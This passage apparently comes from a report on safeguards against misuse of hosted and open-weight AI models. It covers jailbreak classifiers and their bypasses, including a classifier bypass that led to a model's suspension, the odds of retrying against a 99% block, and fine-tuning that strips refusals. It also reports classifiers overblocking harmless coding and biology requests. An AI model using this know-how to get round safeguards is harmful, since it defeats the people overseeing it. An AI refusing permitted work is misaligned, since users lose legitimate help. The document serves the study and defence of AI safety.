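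Before using the new classifier, the provider tests it on other harmless requests. The provider can also run the classifier silently on real traffic and record what it would have blocked, which engineers call a shadow deployment. For significant changes, Anthropic usually runs a dedicated bug bounty too. The provider then installs the new version on its servers. Because customers also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, Anthropic regularly sends identical test requests to each platform to check that they all block the same things.

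### Results from one example of each attack

Peng and colleagues tested the idea with six published types of attack on GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Mistral. They gave each defence a few successful examples of every attack and measured how often new attempts succeeded. Some new attempts used the same version of the attack, while others used a variant that was not in the examples. The harmful requests in the tests also differed from those in the examples.

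Retraining the classifier worked best of the five repairs compared. Given one example of each attack, the retrained classifier cut the success rate by 99.6% for versions it had seen and by 93.6% for unseen variants. Among previously successful attacks, about one in 240 of the seen versions and about one in 16 of the variants still got through. Filtering out attacks with text-matching rules written by a language model also worked well on seen versions but considerably worse on variants.

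Most of the benefit came from proliferation, the generation of variants of each attack. Averaged over seen and unseen versions, the retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks with no generated variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 generation attempts per attack. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose, but this result may overstate how well the method works because the researchers took harmless requests for both training and testing from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

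The experiment also assumed that the provider would recognise a successful attack afterwards, which can be difficult, as the previous section showed. The variants stood in for attackers who adapt, but nobody was trying to defeat this repair. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew how the system worked might design attacks to exploit it.

Repairs seem to take longer in practice. Anthropic wrote in its February risk report that it had fixed all but the latest of the universal jailbreaks it knew of from its bug bounty and outside testers, but that these "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It did not say how long. It knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public in more than six months, so the delays may not have helped many attackers.

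### Constitutional Classifiers

Rapid response begins with an attack, but a provider can also train a classifier in advance on a description of what it should block, then add new attacks as they appear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate requests and answers of each kind, and translated, reworded and disguised these to vary the training data. The constitution allows recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. To cover a new kind of harm, Anthropic can add an entry and generate new training data.

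One system used a classifier for the user's request and another for the answer. The second rescored the answer after each word fragment the model produced, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 who actively took part spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by the company's estimate. None of them got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparently successful report showed that blocking misuse also depends on the program around the classifier, because a software error kept sending text to the user for a short time after the classifier had flagged it.

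This prototype refused too many harmless requests for Anthropic to sell it. The researchers then built a more practical version, but in the paper they tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attacks instead of human attackers. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The often-quoted 3,000 hours of human testing therefore apply to the prototype, while the modest rise in refusals was measured on the later version.

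In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude guarded by classifiers online for a week and challenged the public to break it. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the 339 people who passed at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak. Participants had an advantage over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

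### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation the system needs. They first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that judges each answer together with its request, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. This worked better but needed 50% more computation. They then used a small classifier to check all conversations and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger one. Because the small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, its false positives use computing time but don't annoy customers.

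In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has to calculate anyway while it writes. The probe estimates the probability that a conversation is harmful as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \psi + b)$$

where $\psi$ is the list of the model's internal numbers at that point in the text, $w$ and $b$ are values learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. By the researchers' estimate, a probe needs about 20,000 times less arithmetic per word fragment than even a small separate classifier. It passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, where the system combined its score with that of a full classifier.

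The company's testers attacked each version. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares the results.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Added computing cost (older system = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older type, with two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
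| One classifier for request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the additional computing at roughly 1%, down from 23.7% for the first system. This large reduction is credible, and it removes one of the main commercial reasons for a provider to leave its models less protected.

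The improvement in security is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which did not work on all eight questions. If the final system were as weak as the older type, testers would have found 3.7 on average in the same number of attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the payments to testers changed during the testing. The final system is probably stronger than the older type, but the test can't show that it is stronger than the two versions in between.

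Anthropic also says the new system refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original (0.05% versus 0.38%). The 0.38% figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations in which the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for a system of the older type on real traffic, which would make the reduction about a third. The two-stage system without a probe refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the new system, but it added about eight times as much computation.

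Most customers would hardly notice a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. But the refusals probably fall mainly on people who work with chemicals and microbes, and in an earlier test the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Anthropic exempts some of these people. A large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and since November 2025 Anthropic has granted them to individual employees instead of whole organisations. The exemptions make the classifier less disruptive, but a key stolen from an exempt user would be far more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one.

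### How long outside experts need

Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the protected model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, provides an outside check. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The UK government said the time its testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, and Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gave the times as ten minutes and seven hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The testers have found weaknesses in every system they examined, and in February 2026 the institute announced that it could still produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

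The protection also depends heavily on the provider and the subject. Davies said that among the latest models, some providers' models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others took about five hours. His team needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes to get other harmful content. He attributes the differences to how much work companies put into safeguards, since a model's general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaking. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. A provider can therefore make some kinds of misuse much harder, but hosting alone does not, and companies have concentrated their safeguards on a few subjects.

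Seven hours is far less than the thousands that Anthropic's testers spent, but the figures are hard to compare because the institute's staff are professionals and not every system they tested had Anthropic's classifiers. Skill clearly matters, though. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the team's two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort, after the paid testers had found none. Total testing hours are therefore a poor guide to how a system would fare against skilled attackers.

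### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most public test of a repair so far came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the release.

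Anthropic had also deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It divides cyber requests into four groups. It blocks those that mostly benefit criminals, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk tasks that security professionals also do every day, such as breaking into a client's network with permission. In principle, it allows plainly harmless work such as debugging. The remaining group is lower-risk tasks, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other models could find too. Anthropic would like to allow most of these but blocks a large share as a "safety margin", so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only tasks of little value.

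Researchers at Amazon found a way past them and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

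The software developer Simon Willison recorded how quickly the suspension took effect in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). He quotes Anthropic as saying that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. His script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, received its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. The model was unavailable a minute later, less than five hours after the order. The government could cut off access this way because one company controlled the model, which is also why critics of hosting worry about political leverage over providers.

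Anthropic then trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique, working with the government and consulting Amazon. Selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The repair took less than three weeks, including time spent on negotiations. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user sees a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

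### What Anthropic claimed about the repair

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how much they varied. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, a repaired classifier also stopped more than 99% of attacks it had seen but did noticeably worse on new variants.

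Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would be valuable independent support, but the claim comes from Anthropic's own announcement. The government lifted the order, which suggests that it was satisfied but doesn't show which tests persuaded it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* repeats the 99% figure from the same announcement, so it isn't a second source.

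There is better evidence for the side effects. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, although it had a commercial reason to play this down. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that some users found coding tasks more restricted and had basic biology questions blocked. According to The Decoder, users had already complained about excessive caution after the first release.

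Anthropic also tested whether the bypass had given anyone a new ability. It reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it made the bypass look minor and the government's order excessive. The DeepLearning.AI article describes the incident more seriously, as researchers obtaining information about how to conduct a cyberattack. But the article discloses that Ng sits on Amazon's board, so it isn't a neutral source either.

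If Anthropic's comparison is right, the repair worked as a block but probably did little for security, because an attacker who wanted help with those vulnerabilities could download Kimi K2.7. The repair also interrupted programmers with harmless requests more often. It did remove the government's objection, which may have been reason enough for the company to make it.

### Rating how bad a jailbreak is

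Part of the difficulty in June was that the company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
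- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The scores add up to a severity level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the scoring underestimates the danger, but they cannot lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

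A jailbreak that adds no capability is automatically rated level 0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can find the flaw.

If Anthropic is right about what other models could do, the Amazon bypass would score at or near zero on capability gain, which would put it at or near the bottom of the scale. Yet it led to the worldwide suspension of a leading model. A shared scale might have prevented the suspension, provided the government accepted Anthropic's tests of rival models. Severity on the scale also depends on what other developers have released. As open-weight models improve, the same jailbreak of a hosted model becomes less serious because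 it adds less to what an attacker can already do.

### A hundred attempts at a 99% block

Even a block that stops 99% of attempts gives little protection against someone who can try as often as they like. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts, which a simple program could make in minutes.

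Suppose instead that the provider closes an account after five blocked attempts. The chance of success per account falls to about 5%, and the attacker needs 20 accounts to make the same 100 attempts. Each account takes time and perhaps money to set up, and gives investigators another chance to link the accounts. The classifier is no more accurate than before, but each attempt it blocks now counts towards closing the account.

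Real attempts aren't independent. If the classifier recognises a technique well, repeating it may never work, while a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. One success may also be of limited use. Anthropic expects a novice trying to make a biological weapon to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. At a 1% success rate per attempt, getting 30 answers would take about 3,000 attempts, nearly all of them blocked and visible to the provider. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker could ask all 30 questions without being blocked, which is why Anthropic pays the most for those.

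False positives make repeated blocks harder to interpret. A programmer who sends 200 requests a day and has 1% of them wrongly blocked will reach five blocks in under three days. The provider can't ban every such user, so it has to allow more blocks before a ban, look at how quickly they come, or have someone read the requests. A wide safety margin like Fable 5's makes this worse because it blocks more harmless requests.

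It is not entirely clear how much of this monitoring Anthropic does. In 2025 it suggested investigating users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. By February 2026 it had reduced its use of offline monitoring (the later review of stored conversations) to find jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, because the results were not "actionable enough to prioritize". It does follow up some blocks, since the chikungunya investigation began with one. To find such jailbreaks, it relies mostly on its bug bounty and on contractors who search criminal forums. These can find methods that people share or sell, but not those an attacker keeps private.

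Peng and colleagues point out that quick repairs help most when each failure does little harm and the attacker needs the model for a long time. A provider that took two or three weeks to make a repair could still interrupt a weapons project lasting months, but against a theft as quick as the one by the ShinyHunters affiliates, the classifier has to work the first time.

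## What changes once the weights are public

When Anthropic repaired the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, every customer got the new classifier and nobody could keep using the old one. This illustrates the third premise of the argument for hosting, that a block reaches every copy of the model in use and users cannot remove it. When people say that a developer loses control of a model by publishing its weights, "control" covers four separate powers. The table shows how much of each the developer keeps, depending on who runs the model.

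| What the developer may want to do | Its own hosted model | Open weights run by an inference host | Open weights run by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Only if the host agrees | No |
| Make users switch to a safer version | Yes | Only if the host agrees | No |
| Keep a separate filter running | Yes | Only if the host agrees | No |
| Prevent changes to the weights | Yes, except through fine-tuning it sells | No, since anyone can download them | No, but it can make some changes harder |

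Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that disabling a filter is trivial for anyone who runs their own copy of a model. Researchers have suggested encrypting the weights or tying them to approved chips, but nobody has shown that this works for a leading model. A model restricted in this way would also not really be open, because people couldn't run it freely.

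Most users have no reason to evade the developer, though. A company that builds a customer-service tool will probably install the safer version and keep the filter. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that filters are still worth publishing because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled attackers and give other developers something to build on. So the developer can no longer withdraw, replace or filter the model for a determined user, but keeps some of that power over users as a whole.

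The developer can't stop a hostile user from editing the weights on their own computer, but it can affect how much work an edit takes and what knowledge the edited model will contain. Most of the technical research described below focuses on this.

### GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and taken down its own copy, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

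Casper and colleagues compare what OpenAI could have done in each case. They do not claim that gpt-oss-120b needed a recall.

Hosting also has a drawback, since central control spreads mistakes as fast as repairs. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update for all users because it controlled which version they used, but it had used the same control to impose the update, even on people who were happy with the old version. A company running gpt-oss-120b on its own machines could have tested an update first and declined it.

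GPT-4o's flattery was also a malfunction. Most businesses would want to fix a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, so a corrected open-weight model would probably have reached many of their customers. People who deliberately misuse a model have little reason to install a fix meant to stop them.

### Fixes that depend on volunteers

Even well-meaning users may keep a faulty version for a long time. Concordia AI and Z.AI note that a fix to an open-weight model works only if the developers who built on it choose to adopt it. Many of them have altered the model, which makes adopting the fix harder. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, and models given further general training accounted for another 16%.

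When the original developer publishes a safer version, these altered models stay the same. Each maintainer has to repeat their training on the new weights and check the result. In the same study, models at least two steps removed from the original made up 7% of downloads, so a fix would have to pass through two or more maintainers to reach them.

Download figures count how many copies were fetched, so they don't measure how long an old version stays in use. There are signs that it can be years. Casper and colleagues list the image models that two 2025 studies highlighted as common tools for making deepfakes, including Stable Diffusion 1.x, whose technical paper dates from 2021. Some people evidently still prefer it, even though image models have improved greatly since then.

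### Models with their refusals removed

Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the harmful information in its weights. Removing the refusals is easy partly because it doesn't require adding that information back. People who do this often publish the modified model for others to use.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the most detailed count of models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, covering those published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), looked for such models among more than 700,000 on the same site. Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* give only the number of search results.

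| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Models without safeguards, to March 2025 | 11,598 |
| Casper | Results for two search terms, November 2025 | About 7,000 |
| 10a Labs | Models altered by their makers, to March 2026 | 3,471, plus 8,164 repackaged copies |
| CBS News | Results for one search term, October 2026 | More than 8,000 |

These figures aren't comparable. Search results depend on what people call their models, and some are wrong. 10a Labs had GPT-5 check the 17,727 entries its searches found, and rejected about 30% of them. But all four counts are in the thousands, so removing safeguards is clearly routine.

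It also seems to be getting more common. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 42 new models of this kind in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. In 10a Labs' data, people produced about 89 newly altered models a month until November 2025, when a program that automates the work appeared. Over the next four and a half months, they produced about 338 a month. The number of accounts making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, which suggests the program brought in people who had lacked the skill.

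Most of these models are probably of little use to a serious attacker. About 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and home computers, and many people want them for fiction or sexual role-play. The company also found 1,643 published applications that use such models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes. This classification is based on what the applications are for and doesn't cover how many people used them or whether anyone came to harm.

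The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware to run and alter, so Concordia AI and Z.AI expect the danger from those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But such a group can publish its altered model. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the counts make it easy to believe for popular models.

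### Copies of copies

10a Labs argues that altered models are hard to get rid of because copies remain even if Hugging Face deletes the original. People repackage each altered model 2.4 times on average, usually compressing it to run on ordinary computers and often publishing it under a different account.

The same data suggest that a platform could do more than this implies. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, and one of them, which had published 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Removing a few large accounts could make altered models considerably harder to find. Hugging Face has mostly not tried, judging by *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which found that the site had flagged only 16.5% of the models as breaching its content policy. Even a strict platform couldn't delete files that people had already downloaded, and anyone with a copy could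 upload it elsewhere.

Only one person has to remove a safeguard from an open-weight model, because others can copy the altered model for free. In a hypothetical case where the removal cost $10,000 and 1,000 people used the result, the cost would be $10 per person. Attackers can also share a jailbreak of a hosted model, but they all need a new one once the provider learns of it and blocks it. Nobody can take the altered open-weight model away from them, so they never have to pay for the removal again.

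### Synthetic images of child abuse

Some of the best-documented harm comes from image generators. *Second Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, states that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, as saying that offenders prefer these models because they can run them offline on their own devices, with little chance of moderation or detection.

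Anthropic can check the files that people upload to its hosted models, but no company sees the files on an offender's own computer. Offenders also don't need a model as good as the best hosted one. They can seriously harm a real child by copying the child's face with an old or small image generator, so how quickly open-weight models are catching up matters less for this crime than for cyberattacks.

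Developers could reduce the harm from deepfakes by choosing training data so that a model never learns to make them well. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of the image and video models commonly used for deepfakes. Only two reports mentioned selecting data for safety, each in three sentences or fewer. The other developers may have done so without reporting it.

### Training a model to resist tampering

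Researchers have been trying for several years to make safeguards survive further training. One approach, called unlearning, adjusts a finished model until it does badly on a dangerous subject. Another simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks stop working.

Defences against harmful fine-tuning have a poor record. Researchers test them by fine-tuning the protected model on harmful material and measuring how long the defence lasts, often in steps. Each step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. Inventors of defences often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers have attacked the same kinds of defence, even the best have lasted only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. In his talk, Casper put the limit lower, at "a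 few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best". Clare and colleagues report that attackers can reverse unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite a study in which ten examples, all unrelated to the dangerous subject, were enough.

That last result suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge instead of deleting it, because ten unrelated examples could not bring the knowledge back unless it was still in the weights. The inventors' own tests are also too easy, because each defence usually prepares a model for a narrow class of attack and an attacker can choose a different one. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent in general, which gives developers a reason not to use them.

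Casper and colleagues examined ten widely downloaded language models and found no mention of tamper-resistant training in their documentation. Only gpt-oss came with a published test of what hostile fine-tuning could do to it. A company gains little commercially from a defence that makes its model slightly worse and that somebody will eventually break.

Even a much more durable defence might offer little protection in practice. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Overcoming a defence that lasts ten times longer would then cost perhaps hundreds of dollars, and an attacker would only have to do it once to produce a model that thousands of people could use. They suggest that finding suitable training examples might be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing, but they consider this uncertain.

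### Leaving the knowledge out

Unlearning is meant to remove something a model has already learned. A developer can instead remove the dangerous material from the training data, so that there is nothing to recover. If somebody then strips out the model's refusals, the model will answer every question, but the dangerous ones badly.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out text related to biological threats in several stages, trained models on what was left, and then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps, about ten times as many as models that researchers had tried to protect after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, so the extra computing is not a serious objection. O'Brien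 and Casper worked on both this study and the survey that describes it, so the survey is not an independent check, but other groups have also found that filtering greatly reduces what a model knows about biological threats.

The limits are considerable:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that theirs could answer questions about biological threats when the answer was in a text supplied with the question. Many models can now search the web, so a user may not even have to find the text.
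- The filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, which could make a model less useful to biologists.
- Results depend on how the developer does the filtering. OpenAI researchers found that the filtering they tried on gpt-oss was ineffective.
- The developer has to know what is dangerous before training starts, so filtering can't help against a danger that someone discovers after release.

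How much the first limit matters depends on how well a model can use reference material on a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Human experts search the web for technical answers better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with web access would still be less helpful on that subject than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly on large models.

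### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is in texts that a developer can identify and do without. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is specialised facts and laboratory experience, which a model is unlikely to work out from general reading and most customers will never ask about. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering. It works less well for very narrow topics and for simple behaviour such as being rude.

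Hacking skills are much harder to separate from skills that customers want. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding whether the aim is to repair or exploit it, and much of that understanding comes from ordinary code. A developer could remove manuals for attackers from the training data, but a model that is good at programming might still be able to find the flaws. Removing the code as well would ruin the model's ability to program, which is one of the most valuable things a language model does. It is still unclear whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also weakening defence.

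The two fields also differ in how much a model can find out for itself. A model working on software can run a program, see what happens and try again within a few seconds. But reasoning alone can't establish how a particular virus behaves in an animal, so somebody has to do the experiment or the model has to have read about it.

### Dangerous knowledge in a removable module

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with a good use for it. Anthropic calls it a blunt instrument because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wanted to offer advanced virology to a vetted laboratory but to no one else would have to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest ones.

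Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way round this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of them work at AE Studio, a technology company, and two work at Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, keeps each sensitive subject in a separate part of the model that the developer can remove.

A language model consists of many layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. GRAM adds several small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the list that the main block of a layer receives, the output is

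$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main block, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is switched on and 0 if it is off.

The difficult part is getting virology knowledge into the virology module. When the model trains on a virology paper, that module is switched on and always learns from the paper. In the main experiment, the rest of the model learned from such texts only about half the time. When the model trains on ordinary text, the main part always learns. In about a fifth of these cases, a randomly chosen module is switched on too, so that the main part learns to work both with and without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

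To measure how much goes, Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one trained on everything:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training after which the ordinary model does as well as the tested model}}{\text{full training of the ordinary model}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model does. A ratio of 0.6 means it predicts that text only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

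The first test of GRAM used two million computer-generated children's stories, with four topics standing in for dangerous ones. On retained topics, GRAM scored 0.95 on average, and separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. Neither score is close to zero because a model trained on thousands of other stories can predict much of any story.

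They then trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, scientific papers and code, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. GRAM again kept and removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, and it resisted hostile fine-tuning better than unlearning did. When only some of the sensitive texts were labelled, it removed far more of the knowledge than filtering did, which matters because real filters always miss some documents. One training run produced all five versions the researchers wanted, with about a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models.

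A developer could publish an open-weight model without its dangerous modules and keep the complete version on its own servers for vetted customers. In an AE Studio press release, Dario Amodei calls the research one of several "promising methods for improving the safety of open-weights models". Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, says in the same release that the removal held "even when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in".

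The simulated attackers were fairly weak. They fine-tuned the model on about half a million word fragments per subject, roughly an eightieth of what each module had learned from. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with much more data or computing power should be able to recover part of the knowledge, as they could with filtered models. Their largest model had 5 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. The gap between models with and without the knowledge widened as the models grew, which is encouraging, but AE Studio calls the work preliminary.

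The cybersecurity result also offers limited reassurance because that module learned from research papers, while ordinary programming code went into the main part of the model. The experiment shows that GRAM can remove knowledge of the cybersecurity literature, but a model that programs very well might still be able to attack software without that knowledge.

On the forum LessWrong, one person asked whether Roland and colleagues' method would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves. Another replied that an attacker would at least have to supply millions of words of virology and pay for the model to process them. That would slow down an amateur more than a state laboratory.

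### Fine-tuning a hosted model

Providers that sell fine-tuning face some of the same problems. Concordia AI and Z.AI note that these services can override a hosted model's safeguards, and researchers did this in several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals, so a company that only wanted a better customer-service assistant might make it less safe by accident.

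The provider can inspect fine-tuning examples before it trains on them, but an attacker can disguise harmful examples as innocent ones, and researchers haven't found a reliable way to detect this. A provider that offers fine-tuning to everyone therefore can't be sure that a fine-tuned model will still refuse what the original was trained to refuse.

The provider still has the other powers in the table. It can run its usual classifiers on all of the customised model's inputs and outputs, move the customer to a newer base model, or delete the customised version. An attacker who manages to weaken the model's refusals can use it only until the provider notices, and nobody else can download it.

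## Whether a blocked attacker can use another model

A provider that bans an attacker can't stop them from downloading another model. The fourth premise of the argument for hosting is that a blocked attacker has no equally capable model to turn to. Whether that is true depends on the kind of attack, and it changes over time because open-weight models keep matching the abilities hosted models had some months earlier.

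### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what hosted models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. A model that writes phishing emails no better than the templates criminals already share has a marginal risk near zero.

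*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists six steps for assessing the risk added by releasing a model's weights. The analyst specifies who might use the model to cause what harm, then examines how much of that harm happens without open-weight models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

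In February 2024, when Llama 2 was a typical open-weight model, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. Their finding was mainly that the evidence was weak, though they did consider the risk low in some cases, such as automated searches for software vulnerabilities. That assessment is now outdated, but they expected the risk to change as models improved.

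The answer also depends heavily on what the model is compared with. An open-weight model that can attack a company's network adds a lot to what a criminal could do with web search, but perhaps very little to what they could do with last month's open-weight model. If every developer compares its model only with the previous release, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk keeps growing.

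Blocking an attacker from a hosted model prevents only the harm that the attacker could not have done with the best unmonitored model.

### An illustration with 1,000 attempts

Suppose that attackers make $N$ attempts to misuse a hosted model, the provider blocks a share $b$ of them, and a share $s$ of the blocked attackers can do the same thing with another model. Then

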